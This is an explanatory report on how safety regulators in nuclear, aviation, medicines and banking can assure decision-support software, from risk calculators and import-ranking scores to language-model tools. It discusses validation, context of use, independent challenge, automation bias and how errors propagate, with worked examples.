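# Assuring AI decision-support software in safety-critical regulatory bodies

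## What these tools do and what it means to assure them

Safety regulators are public bodies that license and police hazardous activities in areas such as nuclear power, aviation, medicines, hospitals and workplaces. Their staff have long used computers to estimate risks, and many now also use software to choose what to inspect and to search or summarise safety documents. All of this is decision-support software, which means its output informs a decision that a person or board formally makes. Assuring it means gathering and testing evidence that people can rely on its output for a stated purpose. This is hard partly because the people accountable for the decision often have no expertise in the software, and some see only a paragraph about its result.

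### What regulators decide, and who takes part

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Regulatory framework* lists the functions of a nuclear safety regulator: writing rules, authorising facilities, reviewing safety information before authorisation and again over a facility's life, inspecting, enforcing, and consulting the public. Most of the resulting decisions are about whether to grant a licence, where to inspect, and whether to order a correction when a risk is found, including one that nobody foresaw at licensing. The IAEA wants the depth of review and the amount of inspection to match the size of the radiation risk, which helps explain the appeal of software that quantifies risk.

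A technical reviewer, usually an engineer or scientist, examines the evidence and writes a note, which a manager accepts or sends back. Above them sits a board, whose role varies between regulators. The commissioners who head the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) vote on written papers from their staff, under procedures in the NRC's *Decision Documents* (2016). At Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the chief nuclear inspector and qualified staff, not the chair and non-executive members, are responsible for issuing, amending or revoking licences. The board makes sure that risk management and internal control work (ONR, 2023). Either body may be a non-specialist board, a group that decides or oversees decisions without expertise in the software behind its papers. Commissioners have to judge whether an output is good enough for the vote in front of them, while ONR non-executives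 have to judge whether the organisation would notice bad outputs.

The NRC and ONR can both draw on outside advisers. The NRC notifies its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards when it publishes a staff paper, and the committee may hold open meetings on the subject. ONR's audit committee can pay for specialist advice or co-opt an expert for up to a year.

### Three families of tool

A risk calculator turns counts and assumptions into an estimate of how likely harm is. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one for safety problems that come up in fleets of large aircraft, which the FAA's *TARAM Handbook* explains, but an invented nuclear case shows the mechanics more simply. Suppose that several plants share a type of relief valve, and that their operators report 4 failures to open in 2,000 tests. The calculator multiplies that failure rate (0.002) by how often a plant needs the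 valve (say once in ten years, or 0.1 a year) and by the chance that the other safeguards fail on the same occasion (say 0.01):

0.002 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000002

That is two serious accidents per million plant-years. If the regulator orders a replacement at ten per million, the valve stays in service.

A ranking score puts sites or shipments in order so that a regulator with few inspectors can send them where problems are most likely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a system called PREDICT to screen the imports it regulates. FDA's privacy assessment of the system (2026) describes a rules engine that takes in the product, its ingredients, the country of origin, and the firms involved and their record of recalls, violations and laboratory results. The engine then produces a risk score and a percentile rank for each line of an import entry. According to an undated FDA poster on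 a rules-based import tool, very probably the same one, the software compares the percentile with a threshold, which varies with the type of import, and recommends holding the product for an officer or letting it through. Lines with relatively low risk enter the country without further review. The rest go to a human reviewer who, according to FDA's *Entry Review*, can release the product, ask for documents, call for an examination or request detention.

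FDA records PREDICT as not using artificial intelligence, although FDA's public page *Entry Screening Systems and Tools* mentions data mining and pattern discovery. The label matters little for assurance, because a badly chosen threshold or a mistyped firm number can do the same damage in a table of rules as in a neural network.

Language models are AI systems that read and generate text, such as those behind chatbots. A reviewer might ask one which earlier licence applications relied on the same relief valve and get a paragraph with citations. The software fetches passages from a document store and the model answers from them, a technique called retrieval. At a March 2026 meeting held by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), regulators from 15 member countries presented tools for summaries, document search and simulation. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* lists a retrieval and drafting assistant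 as already deployed. One conclusion of the NEA meeting was that such tools need clear success criteria. These are harder to write for text than for a number, because a summary of a long safety case can omit the most important fact even if every sentence in it is true.

Some plans do not fit neatly into one family. Marshall (2026) reported in *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information* that Britain's medicines regulator intends to use AI to identify possible safety problems with medicines earlier. That could well involve both reading reports and ranking them.

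### From source data to decision

The valve figure depends on test results logged by technicians. Suppose that staff at one plant counted a valve as working if it stuck at first but opened on the second try. If 20 of the 2,000 results were logged this way, the true number of failures is 24 and the failure rate is 0.012. The answer then becomes 12 per million, which is above the threshold for replacement. Nobody could find this error by checking the calculator alone, because its arithmetic is correct either way.

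An analyst then merges files from several operators, deletes duplicates and fills gaps. Each step can introduce a mistake that nobody can find later if the analyst keeps no record of the step. The model also depends on assumptions. Multiplying by 0.01 assumes that a valve failure doesn't change the chance that the other safeguards will work. If one maintenance crew neglected both the valve and the other safeguards, the right factor might be 0.1, and the original 4 failures would give 20 per million.

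The reviewer's note is probably the fullest account that anyone will write. With only four failures, the true rate could by chance alone be anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.005 (a 95% confidence interval). A careful reviewer would therefore give the risk as between 0.5 and 5 per million and identify the assumption about the other safeguards as the weak point.

Much of this detail is lost before it reaches the board. NRC procedures call for a concise summary of any paper longer than five pages, covering the major issues, the recommendation and any dissenting views. Such a summary may cover the valve in one sentence, saying that the estimated risk is below the threshold for replacement. That sentence is accurate, but it omits the range, the assumption and the origin of the counts. Papers should also discuss any significant differing opinions among staff, but the NRC's list of what papers should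 contain has no matching item for uncertainty in a calculation, and a doubt that nobody voiced will not appear as a differing opinion. If a language model writes the summary, software also selects what to leave out, and the reviewer has to compare the summary with the original as well.

### Checking the software, checking the data

*Verification* means checking that software does what its specification says. An engineer who enters 4 failures in 2,000 tests and confirms that the calculator returns 0.002 is verifying it. *Validation* means checking that outputs match reality well enough for the intended use, for instance by comparing the number of valve failures a model predicted for last year with the number that occurred. A calculator can pass verification and still fail validation if the valve failures entered into it were miscounted. Some machine-learning developers also use "validation"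 for a step in tuning a model while they build it, so anyone told that a product "is validated" can reasonably ask what it was validated against. FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), avoids using the word for tuning.

The same guidance is built around *context of use*, meaning the exact question an output helps answer and how much weight the output carries in the answer. One of FDA's examples is a camera system that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch independently, so the decision to release the batch does not rest on the camera alone. Without that sample, the manufacturer would need a much stronger case for trusting the same software. Regulators' acceptance of a tool for one context therefore does not automatically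 extend to others. The valve estimate might be good enough to decide which plant to visit first but too weak to justify leaving the valve in place for ten years.

*Data lineage* is the record of where data came from and every change made to it before it reached the output. Here it would be a log showing which operator sent each test result and who deleted the duplicates. *Input quality* is how accurate, complete, current and relevant the data and assumptions are. For example, test results from before a redesign of the valve may be accurate but no longer relevant. Lineage helps reviewers trace poor-quality data but does not correct it. FDA tests quality directly in its filer evaluation programme by comparing the data that import filers submitted with the underlying entry documents and grading each filer on how serious the discrepancies are.

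### Who can see how an output came about

*Algorithm transparency* is how far a given audience can see how an algorithm produced its output. For example, a reviewer who can see that a firm's past violations raised its score has some transparency. The audience matters because a reviewer, an auditor and a member of the public need to see different things.

A reviewer needs to see the inputs in a case and what happens when one of them changes. FDA's entry reviewers can do something similar by correcting the information in an entry and screening it again. FDA says better data also improve the screening of later shipments.

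Auditors review many cases after the decisions are made, so a clear display at the time of each decision is not enough. FDA staff can change the rules PREDICT uses to score shipments as the agency's priorities change. An auditor who asks in October why a shipment was let through in March needs the rules as they stood in March, the score they produced, any override by a reviewer, and the findings of any examination.

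The public gets less information. FDA does not release PREDICT scores to importers, brokers or anyone else outside the agency, because it considers the system a key investigative tool. It has a fair case, since a firm that could see its score might adjust its paperwork until the score fell. FDA does publish the kinds of data that feed the score, so outsiders can question the design but not a particular result. An auditor with full access becomes more important as a regulator withholds more from the public.

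### Why a human decision does not settle the matter

Agencies often answer doubts about software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The NRC, for example, states that AI is "not used as a substitute for professional judgment". This may be right about who is accountable, but it doesn't establish that the output is reliable. If the software miscounts the valves that stuck, a reviewer's signature does not correct the count. And when PREDICT gives a dangerous shipment a low score, the shipment can pass without any reviewer seeing it.

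When people do look, they may follow the software too readily. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite other evidence that it is wrong, as when a reviewer accepts the valve estimate even though an inspector has emailed about sticking valves. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes errors of commission, acting on bad advice, from errors of omission, failing to act because no alert came. Green compared 41 policy documents that prescribe or discuss human oversight of public-sector algorithms with research on how people use such tools. In Green's reading, most of that research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies ask of them. The policies then give false comfort and shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line staff who operate it.

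Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score in sentencing. The court upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to have one that may only accompany decisions people would have reached anyway. Once a score does change decisions, its accuracy matters regardless of who signs them. The same reasoning applies to a valve estimate in a board paper.

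The evidence for the broader claim is harder to apply to safety regulation. Much of it concerns judges, police and laypeople, many of them making quick decisions about individuals, whereas a nuclear reviewer may have an engineering degree and weeks to decide. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, so human review can work. Green proposes that an agency should have to show that human review works for a particular tool before adopting it, which seems reasonable to ask of a safety regulator too.

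### Why regulators are a special case

A safety regulator may never learn whether an estimate of accident risk was right, because accidents are so rare. At two accidents per million plant-years, 400 plants would have one about every 1,250 years. If the miscounted valves made the true figure 12 per million, the wait would still be about 200 years, too long for anyone to tell the two rates apart within a career. Showing from accident records alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below ten per million would take some 300,000 plant-years without an accident. Regulators therefore have to validate the parts of an estimate, such as how often valves fail in tests, and argue from those parts that the whole estimate is sound.

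Ranking scores get faster feedback because an examination either finds a violation or doesn't. But this feedback comes mainly from shipments that someone chose to examine. FDA also selects some products for surveillance without specifically targeting them, and these checks are more likely to reveal that a low score was wrong.

The other difficulty is that the regulator's data may come from the firms it regulates. Under the IAEA requirements, the applicant must demonstrate safety and the regulator reviews the demonstration. In aviation, the FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023) allows for agreements under which a manufacturer carries out many steps of the safety analysis on its own products, with its own risk methods, while FAA engineers oversee the work. This arrangement makes sense because operators and manufacturers have far more access to their aircraft, and know more about them,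 than the FAA does, as an older report from the US National Academies observed. But the firm that supplies the data has a stake in the result, and the regulator may have no other source. Even if the firm is honest, its view of what counts as a failure ends up in the regulator's software.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Standards and theory set out what people should check and how an input error grows or shrinks on its way to the result, but they cannot show that anyone does the checking. Inquiries come closest to showing how a failure happened, step by step, and who was involved, but they cover only cases that went badly, so they cannot show how often things go right. Outcome studies of ranking scores compare the scores with what inspectors later found, mostly at places the inspectors chose to visit.

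The evidence on language models is newer. Agencies' accounts of their own deployments show which tools are in use and for what purpose, but agencies are rarely neutral judges of the benefits. Tests on set questions measure error rates, though the questions may be tidier than a real licensing file. Audits can establish whether the records behind an algorithm exist and agree with one another. A missing record is a reason to doubt the output but does not prove it wrong. Experiments can isolate what makes people catch or miss a seeded error (a known mistake planted by the researchers), but the participants are often not regulators and their answers have no real consequences. Surveys reach actual staff and board members, but record what they believe they know.

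## What existing standards demand before a model's output is relied on

Nuclear engineers, medicines regulators, bank supervisors and government analysts have each set out what should justify trusting a model's output. Their standards are based on experience and argument, and none of those discussed here comes with a measurement of whether organisations that follow it make fewer mistakes. British government departments have had a shared guide to checking analysis since 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), reports that the Department for Education's quality assurance still missed an error in school funding allocations for 2024-25.

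A hypothetical example shows how the standards differ. A nuclear regulator receives licence applications thousands of pages long, each of which must contain 60 items, such as a fire analysis and a decommissioning plan. The regulator buys a language model to label each application complete or incomplete. Complete applications go to technical reviewers, and incomplete ones go back to the applicant. The model might pass an application that has no fire analysis, or send back a complete one and delay the applicant by several weeks. Staff test the model on 200 old applications, and it catches 36 of the 40 that officers had originally found incomplete.

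### Nuclear: the validity of data and models

Britain's ONR judges the calculations in operators' safety cases (the documents that argue a plant is safe) against eight principles, AV.1 to AV.8. ONR's *Assurance of validity of data and models* gives inspectors detailed advice on them. ONR wrote the principles for calculations such as how a reactor behaves during a fault, but they apply to the completeness tool with little adaptation.

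| Principle | What ONR expects of an operator's analysis | What the completeness tool would need |
|---|---|---|
| AV.1 Theoretical models | The model represents the facility and site adequately | A checklist that matches what reviewers need for each type of licence |
| AV.2 Calculation methods | The method represents the physical and chemical processes, preferably with real data to show it | Results on past applications with known gaps |
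| AV.3 Use of data | The data are valid for the circumstances | Evidence that scanned pages and tables reach the tool in legible form |
| AV.4 Quality assurance | Staff develop, maintain and apply the method under quality procedures | A record of the model version, the instructions given to it and every change |
| AV.5 Documentation | Records allow others to review the method | A file that includes known weaknesses as well as test scores |
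| AV.6 Sensitivity studies | Studies show how far the conclusions depend on assumptions, data and methods | Repeat runs with reworded instructions or reordered files |
| AV.7 Data collection | Operating data check or update the analysis throughout the facility's life | A log of gaps that reviewers later find in files marked complete |
| AV.8 Update and review | The operator reviews the analysis periodically and updates it where necessary | A new test whenever the licensing rules or the model change |

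AV.2 is the most demanding. ONR expects operators to validate a method for each use, over the whole range of conditions in which they use it. Tests on applications for power stations would therefore not justify using the tool on an application for a waste store. Inspectors also watch for operators who tune a method to fit the test data or leave out awkward results, though either can be legitimate if the operator documents the reason. If the completeness tool's developers kept rewording their instructions until it caught 36 of the 40 incomplete files, its results on those files no longer indicate how it will do on new ones. ONR favours blind tests but admits that they are rare.

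When real data are lacking, an operator may compare its method with an independently developed one that is sufficiently different. By the same logic, agreement between two products built on the same language model would provide little assurance.

Sensitivity studies matter most where a small change in input could cause a large change in the result, which engineers call a cliff edge. The completeness tool would have a cliff edge if changing the request from "fire analysis" to "fire hazard assessment" reduced the number of items it caught from 36 to 20. ONR wants a more robust justification in such cases.

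An operator that uses a supplier's code is still responsible for how it uses the output. If it cannot see the supplier's records, it should investigate what it can and record that investigation. ONR inspectors look more closely at calculations that are novel, support an important safety claim or give results close to a limit, and they do not expect a full set of documents for simple number-processing.

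The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) would reduce the eight principles to five, keeping most of their substance, and would add a passage on AI. Under that passage, owners of a safety case should oversee any AI that helps to produce it and tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), UK ONR and US NRC jointly wrote *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter for safety and by how much the AI does without people. If a failure could be serious but someone has time to check the output before acting on it, the regulators want a robust checking process. If there is no time to check, either the AI has to work or a sturdier system has to contain its failure.

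The three regulators warn that apparently minor uses of AI can affect safety indirectly. In their example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts extra demands on its protection systems. The completeness tool seems to belong in the mildest category because it leaves plenty of time and looks like a clerical aid, but it could also affect safety indirectly. If reviewers in a licensing office start to treat the label "complete" as a sign that a colleague has read the file, the office unintentionally loses a check.

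The paper also repeats the old engineering rule of using the simplest technology that will do the job. A web form with 60 compulsory upload fields might do much of the tool's work without any AI, although it could not check whether an uploaded file was a fire analysis or a blank page.

### Medicines: how much weight the model carries

FDA's draft guidance for drug companies lays out seven steps. The company defines the question, defines the context of use, and rates the model risk. It then writes a plan for testing the model, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

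Model risk combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the model's evidence counts relative to other evidence on the same question. *Decision consequence* is how serious the result of a wrong decision could be, taking into account how probable that result is. FDA wants companies to rate the consequence separately from how they use the model, so that a safeguard isn't counted twice. In one of FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a potentially life-threatening side effect. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. The consequence is also high for the camera that checks vials, but the separate batch samples keep the camera's influence low, so the model risk is medium.

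The completeness tool's rating depends on how it is used and which document it checks for. Its influence is low if an officer also goes through the checklist and high if nobody does. The consequence of an error depends on which document is missing. A missing organisation chart may delay the start of the review, but if a fire analysis is missing, the regulator might license a plant without anyone having examined how a fire would spread. It would be sensible to let the tool decide by itself whether the chart is present, and to have an officer check for the fire analysis.

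The FDA requests more evidence for higher-risk models, and some of what it may request for a high-risk model would be hard to supply here. For example, test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, but a supplier may have trained its language model on web text, possibly including old licence applications that regulators have published, and may not disclose this. The 200 test files might then have been in the model's training data.

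The FDA also asks for confidence intervals on all performance figures. If a tool catches 36 of 40 incomplete files, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 76% to 97%, so its true miss rate might be almost one in four. Where a person works with the model, the company should evaluate the two together. If officers who see the tool's labels spot three of its four misses, the combination is much better than the tool alone. But officers could also make the results worse by overruling correct warnings.

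If a model falls short, a company can use other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, put controls around the model, or change the modelling approach. Failing that, it can reject or revise the context of use. Performance can also decline after adoption as new data stop resembling the old, so FDA recommends a maintenance plan that states what to measure, how often, and which results should trigger a new test.

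FDA issued this guidance as a draft in January 2025, and the US health department's guidance database still listed it as a draft in July 2026. That month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that leadership turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles in January 2026, but these too are for drug sponsors, according to *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

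### Banking: people with the standing to object

FDA's steps concern the evidence more than the people who question it, whereas US bank supervisors have given those people more thought. From 2011 the supervisors' main text was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April 2026 but kept its best-known idea, *effective challenge*.

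Effective challenge is critical analysis of a model by people with enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. *Independent challenge* is a more general name for the same kind of review by people who did not build the analysis.

Each condition can fail on its own. A software engineer from another department might be independent of the completeness tool but not notice that a fire analysis describes the wrong building. The licensing officer who would notice may have helped to set up the tool. A junior reviewer might have both the knowledge and the independence, but find that no manager wants to hear about the tool's faults because it has halved the backlog.

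Validation in banking covers whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, how its outputs compare with real outcomes, and whether it keeps performing in use. If a bank needs a model before validation is finished, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. The Federal Reserve also advises banks to consider their models together, since several may share data or assumptions and go wrong at once. The nuclear regulator would have this problem if it used one language model both to check applications for completeness and to summarise them for reviewers. A model that misread scanned tables could pass an application as complete despite an unusable table, then leave that table out of the summary.

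Whether the guidance would cover the completeness tool depends on how the tool works, even though a missing fire analysis is equally dangerous whichever kind of tool overlooks it. The Federal Reserve excludes simple arithmetic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, and generative AI, including language models, which it considers too new and fast-changing. A script that searched each file for 60 headings would therefore fall outside the guidance, as would a language model, but a statistical classifier trained on past applications would probably be covered.

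Banks still have to choose suitable controls for tools that the guidance does not cover. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

### Government analysis: four separate roles

The Government Analysis Function, a network of analysts across the British government, divides responsibility among four roles. The commissioner requests the analysis and sets out its requirements. The analyst designs and carries out the analysis and does the first checks. The assurer reviews those checks, adds others where necessary and reports errors. The approver scrutinises the work of the analyst and assurer and confirms that the assurance was appropriate.

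For the completeness tool, the head of licensing might be the commissioner and the data team the analyst. A licensing specialist from another division could act as assurer and a director as approver. The commissioner and the analyst first agree a specification that includes the acceptable level of risk. If the head of licensing will accept the tool failing to flag one missing fire analysis in a hundred, the data team would need to test it on about 300 applications without a fire analysis, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. The archive might hold only five such applications. The commissioner and the analyst can discuss this without understanding language models, and they should conclude that an officer needs to check for the fire analysis by hand.

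The assurer then reviews the plan to make sure it leaves time and resources for the necessary checks. During the analysis, the assurer can run further tests, and the analyst has to act on the findings as appropriate. At delivery, the analyst describes the tool's limits, the approver challenges the work, and the commissioner should use the tool only as specified. Supporting documents include a log of assumptions that records the effect and reliability of each and who signed it off. The analysis may also have a "sunset date" after which nobody should use it.

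In a small project one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. US bank supervisors also want independent critics, but they are less strict about organisation because they hold that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how a bank arranges its departments. However, a British assurer has less power than the critics the Federal Reserve has in mind, because the assurer only reports, while the approver decides and could sign off despite the assurer's doubts.

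The Government Analysis Function usually counts AI as a black-box model, meaning one whose workings nobody can see or easily explain. For such models, it puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on experts' checks of the outputs. Analysts should consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and decide in advance what would make them retrain the model. To build these skills, Britain's energy department runs sessions in which staff examine a model sabotaged for the exercise.

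### Are the existing standards enough for language models?

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that its framework was "generally sufficient" for AI in the activities it regulates, though some areas might need clarification. A slightly more cautious research report for ONR found the British safety assessment principles strong, but warned that the guidance supporting them would need interpretation and extra reasoning before anyone could apply it meaningfully to machine learning.

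The case for this view is that the principles concern what the evidence must establish, whatever the software is. Comparing outputs with reality makes as much sense for a language model as for a reactor calculation. FDA took the main ideas of its first three steps from a mechanical engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, which suggests that older ideas can be applied to AI. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest a gap analysis for whatever the old standards do not cover. A developer identifies the closest standards, lists where they cannot apply because of something specific to AI, and finds another way to manage the remaining risk.

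However, the standards assume a stable specification and repeatable output, and a language model may have neither. The valve calculator has one right answer for any set of counts and returns it every time. An instruction such as "decide whether this application is complete" has no single right answer, because it leaves the model to determine what counts as a fire analysis. The model may also label the same file differently on two runs. And if the supplier replaces the model, the trial on 200 old applications will have tested software that the regulator no longer uses.

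CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that many existing verification and validation activities may not adequately quantify an AI system's errors, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of most such systems. They add that test results can soon become obsolete if a system keeps changing. In 2026, FDA sought comments on a "competency-based" approach to medical devices that use generative AI, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. This may be a sign that fixed specifications suit such devices poorly.

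One remedy is for the regulator to contract for a named version of the model, freeze its instructions to the model, and test again if either changes. ONR already expects version control from operators. Suppliers withdraw old versions, but ONR's rule for obsolete codes would suit this case. It requires the operator either to justify continued use or to move to a new method and update the analysis.

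Even a fixed version of a language model may give different answers to the same input, because its output is often generated partly at random. The Government Analysis Function accepts that some methods involve randomness and, for repeatability, asks only that repeated runs give results in line with expectations. Staff could run each of the 200 files through the model ten times and report how often the label changed.

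Narrowing the task restores something close to a specification. Staff could ask the AI 60 separate questions, such as whether an application contains an analysis of fire in the turbine hall, instead of asking whether the application is complete. They could require a page number for each item it finds. Ordinary software can then confirm that the page exists and send every "not found" to an officer. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC favour this kind of arrangement, in which conventional systems limit an AI's inputs and outputs. However, it works only if every permitted output is safe, and a permitted output such as "found on page 212" can be wrong, so an officer still has to check the cited page for the most important items.

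Monitoring can reveal a decline that nobody foresaw, but small test sets limit it. Suppose that after an update the tool catches 31 of the 40 incomplete files, missing five it caught before and catching no new ones. Even if the update had made no real difference and each changed label was equally likely to go either way, all five changes would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. Forty files are enough to detect a collapse but not a moderate decline. Live use supplies more cases, but complaints give a biased picture of the tool's errors, because applicants will complain if their files are wrongly returned, while nobody complains about a file that wrongly passes. Staff therefore have to check a random sample of the files marked complete.

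These measures largely answer the objection for a tool with 60 yes-or-no questions. They help less with a model that drafts a safety evaluation, because nobody can list the right answers in advance. The standards still identify what a reviewer should ask about such a draft, but they don't set a pass mark.

### Whom the standards bind

Most of these documents address regulated firms. ONR's inspectors apply the eight principles to operators' safety cases, and FDA wrote its draft for drug companies. The draft excludes AI that only makes operations more efficient, such as in internal workflows or drafting a submission, provided it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. A completeness checker might therefore fall outside the framework, even at a drug company. The Federal Reserve expects its guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in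 assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC do include regulators in their paper's intended audience, but state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

*The Aqua Book* is the exception, because government analysts wrote it for government's own work. The UK Government's 2015 edition offered advice without binding recommendations. The 2025 edition has requirements, marked by the word "shall", including the separation of analyst and assurer. These requirements are weaker than they look, because the UK Government's overall standard for analysis, *Government Functional Standard GovS 010, Analysis*, states that departments "should" follow the book's detailed guidance, and it defines "should" as a recommendation.

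The book covers arm's-length bodies, including executive agencies such as Britain's medicines regulator. In addition to any legal duty to publish or assess algorithms, these bodies should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year. They may omit a model if knowing about it would change how people behave. FDA withholds PREDICT scores for a similar reason.

A regulator could defend lighter rules for its own software on the grounds that a completeness check only decides when the review begins, whereas an operator's calculation may be the main evidence that a reactor is safe. But the regulator has a chance to catch an operator's mistake, while its own mistake may face no further check. This seems to outweigh the case for lighter rules for any tool that determines which parts of a safety case a person will read.

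Some agencies have begun to address their own use of AI. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* states that the agency's drug centre aims to make AI trustworthy in its regulatory work, research and administration. The NRC is working with ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, and GRS, a German nuclear safety research organisation, on a framework for using and evaluating language-processing software in nuclear oversight. Each partner is contributing a case study. The NRC's is on software that classifies and analyses reports of events at nuclear plants.

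## How input errors and missed checks carry through to a decision

Multiplication explains why regulators ask for sensitivity studies and independent checks. Analysts estimate risk by multiplying the probabilities of the events that lead to an accident. Similarly, the number of errors left after each check is the number that reached it multiplied by the share it misses. In both cases, the hardest number to establish is how often the last safeguard fails when the earlier ones have already failed.

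### One wrong input

Suppose that a fault turns up in a type of airliner. A simple estimate of its effect over the coming years is

expected accidents = flights × rate of the fault × chance that the crew fails to cope

In an illustrative case with 50 million flights, a fault occurs on one flight in a million, and the crew fails to cope with one fault in 100.

50,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.5

If crews actually fail 1 time in 10, the answer is 5, and the chance of at least one accident rises from about 39% to over 99%. An error in any input changes the answer by the same proportion, so better counts of flights and faults would not make up for a bad guess about crews. Errors also multiply, so if all three inputs are half what they should be, the answer is an eighth of what it should be.

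The crew factor tends to have the weakest evidence, and it was also a crucial assumption in the FAA's real estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX. Airlines count flights and mechanics log faults, but there is little data on how crews respond to any particular rare fault because few have met it. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the FAA mainly used engineering judgement where it lacked data on how likely a fault was to end in disaster, and its method had no proper way to assess crew reliability.

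The factor also has to describe crews facing this fault, which may set off misleading alarms, not crews in general. Ignoring such a link between failures tends to understate the risk, as the National Academies point out and the valve example shows.

Language models do not yet seem a good source for this kind of number. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often described hazards plausibly but were poor at rating them. The best model scored 0.216, where 1 is perfect, on rating how well the people involved could control the situation, which is the car industry's version of the crew factor.

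### Several uncertain inputs at once

Analysts often test an estimate by moving one input at a time to the ends of its range while holding the others at their central values. Suppose, again for illustration, that they know the number of flights and are 90% sure that each of the other two inputs lies between a third of its central value and three times that value. Moving either input alone lowers the estimate to 0.17 or raises it to 1.5. If the regulator orders a repair whenever the estimate exceeds 2, neither change would trigger one, and the analysts could truthfully tell the board that sensitivity testing did not alter the conclusion. But if both inputs are at the top of their ranges, the estimate is 4.5, which is above the threshold.

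If the two inputs are unrelated, the chance that both are so high is only about 1 in 400. A board needs to know how likely different answers are, which analysts can estimate with Monte Carlo simulation. Software draws a value for each input, multiplies the values, records the answer and repeats this thousands of times. In the example, 90% of the answers would fall between about 0.1 and 2.4, and about 7% would exceed 2.

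These figures assume that each input is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor. The average answer is about 0.8, not 0.5, because high draws raise the average more than low draws lower it.

The draws must also reflect any link between the inputs. If engineers have misunderstood the fault, it may be both more frequent and harder to handle than they think. If the two inputs are perfectly linked, the chance of exceeding 2 doubles to about 15%.

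In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) distinguish uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis, which modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain the answer is, while sensitivity analysis, in their stricter sense, identifies which inputs are responsible. A regulator can use the latter to decide where to spend money. If simulator trials confirmed the crew factor at 0.01, the chance of exceeding 2 would fall from 7% to 2%.

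Geometry shows how little one-at-a-time testing covers. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every test lies within a ball that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only a quarter of one percent of the space. This matters a great deal when inputs interact in ways that nobody can see by inspection. It matters less for a simple product like the accident formula, where setting every input high gives the worst case.

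One-at-a-time tests are still popular, partly because they make it obvious which input caused a change. A less respectable reason, according to Saltelli and colleagues, is that an honest analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range of results and tempt modellers to narrow the inputs until the answer looks better. A board member can therefore ask who chose the input ranges and on what evidence.

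In 2022 the FAA's guidance on aircraft in service had analysts compare only single best estimates with its risk thresholds, and let them decide whether to test the effect of changing one input at a time. The National Academies recommended comparing the whole range of estimates with the threshold. The regulator can accept the risk with reasonable confidence if the range lies entirely below the threshold, and reject it if the range lies entirely above. If the range straddles the threshold, as 0.1 to 2.4 does here, the regulator needs more data or must rely more on other protections, such as safety margins and backup systems.

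### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a draft safety evaluation contains 1,000 checkable statements, ten of which (1%) are wrong. The catch rates below are illustrative, although experimenters have measured real ones.

| Illustrative review | Errors left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who catches 80% | 2 | 89% |
| A second, independent reviewer, who also catches 80% | 0.4 | 34% |
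| A second reviewer, who catches only 40% of what the first missed | 1.2 | 72% |

If a draft contains ten errors and a single reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each one independently, the reviewer will catch all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). The other 89% of such drafts will go out with at least one error, which a board might not expect when told that "our reviewers catch 80% of errors".

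The second reviewers in the table could have identical records. If a colleague catches 80% of errors, a second reviewer who catches 90% of those but only 40% of the ones the colleague misses also catches 80% overall. Testing each reviewer alone would not reveal that they tend to miss the same errors. The regulator would have to give both reviewers the same document with seeded errors, have them check it separately, and count the errors that both missed.

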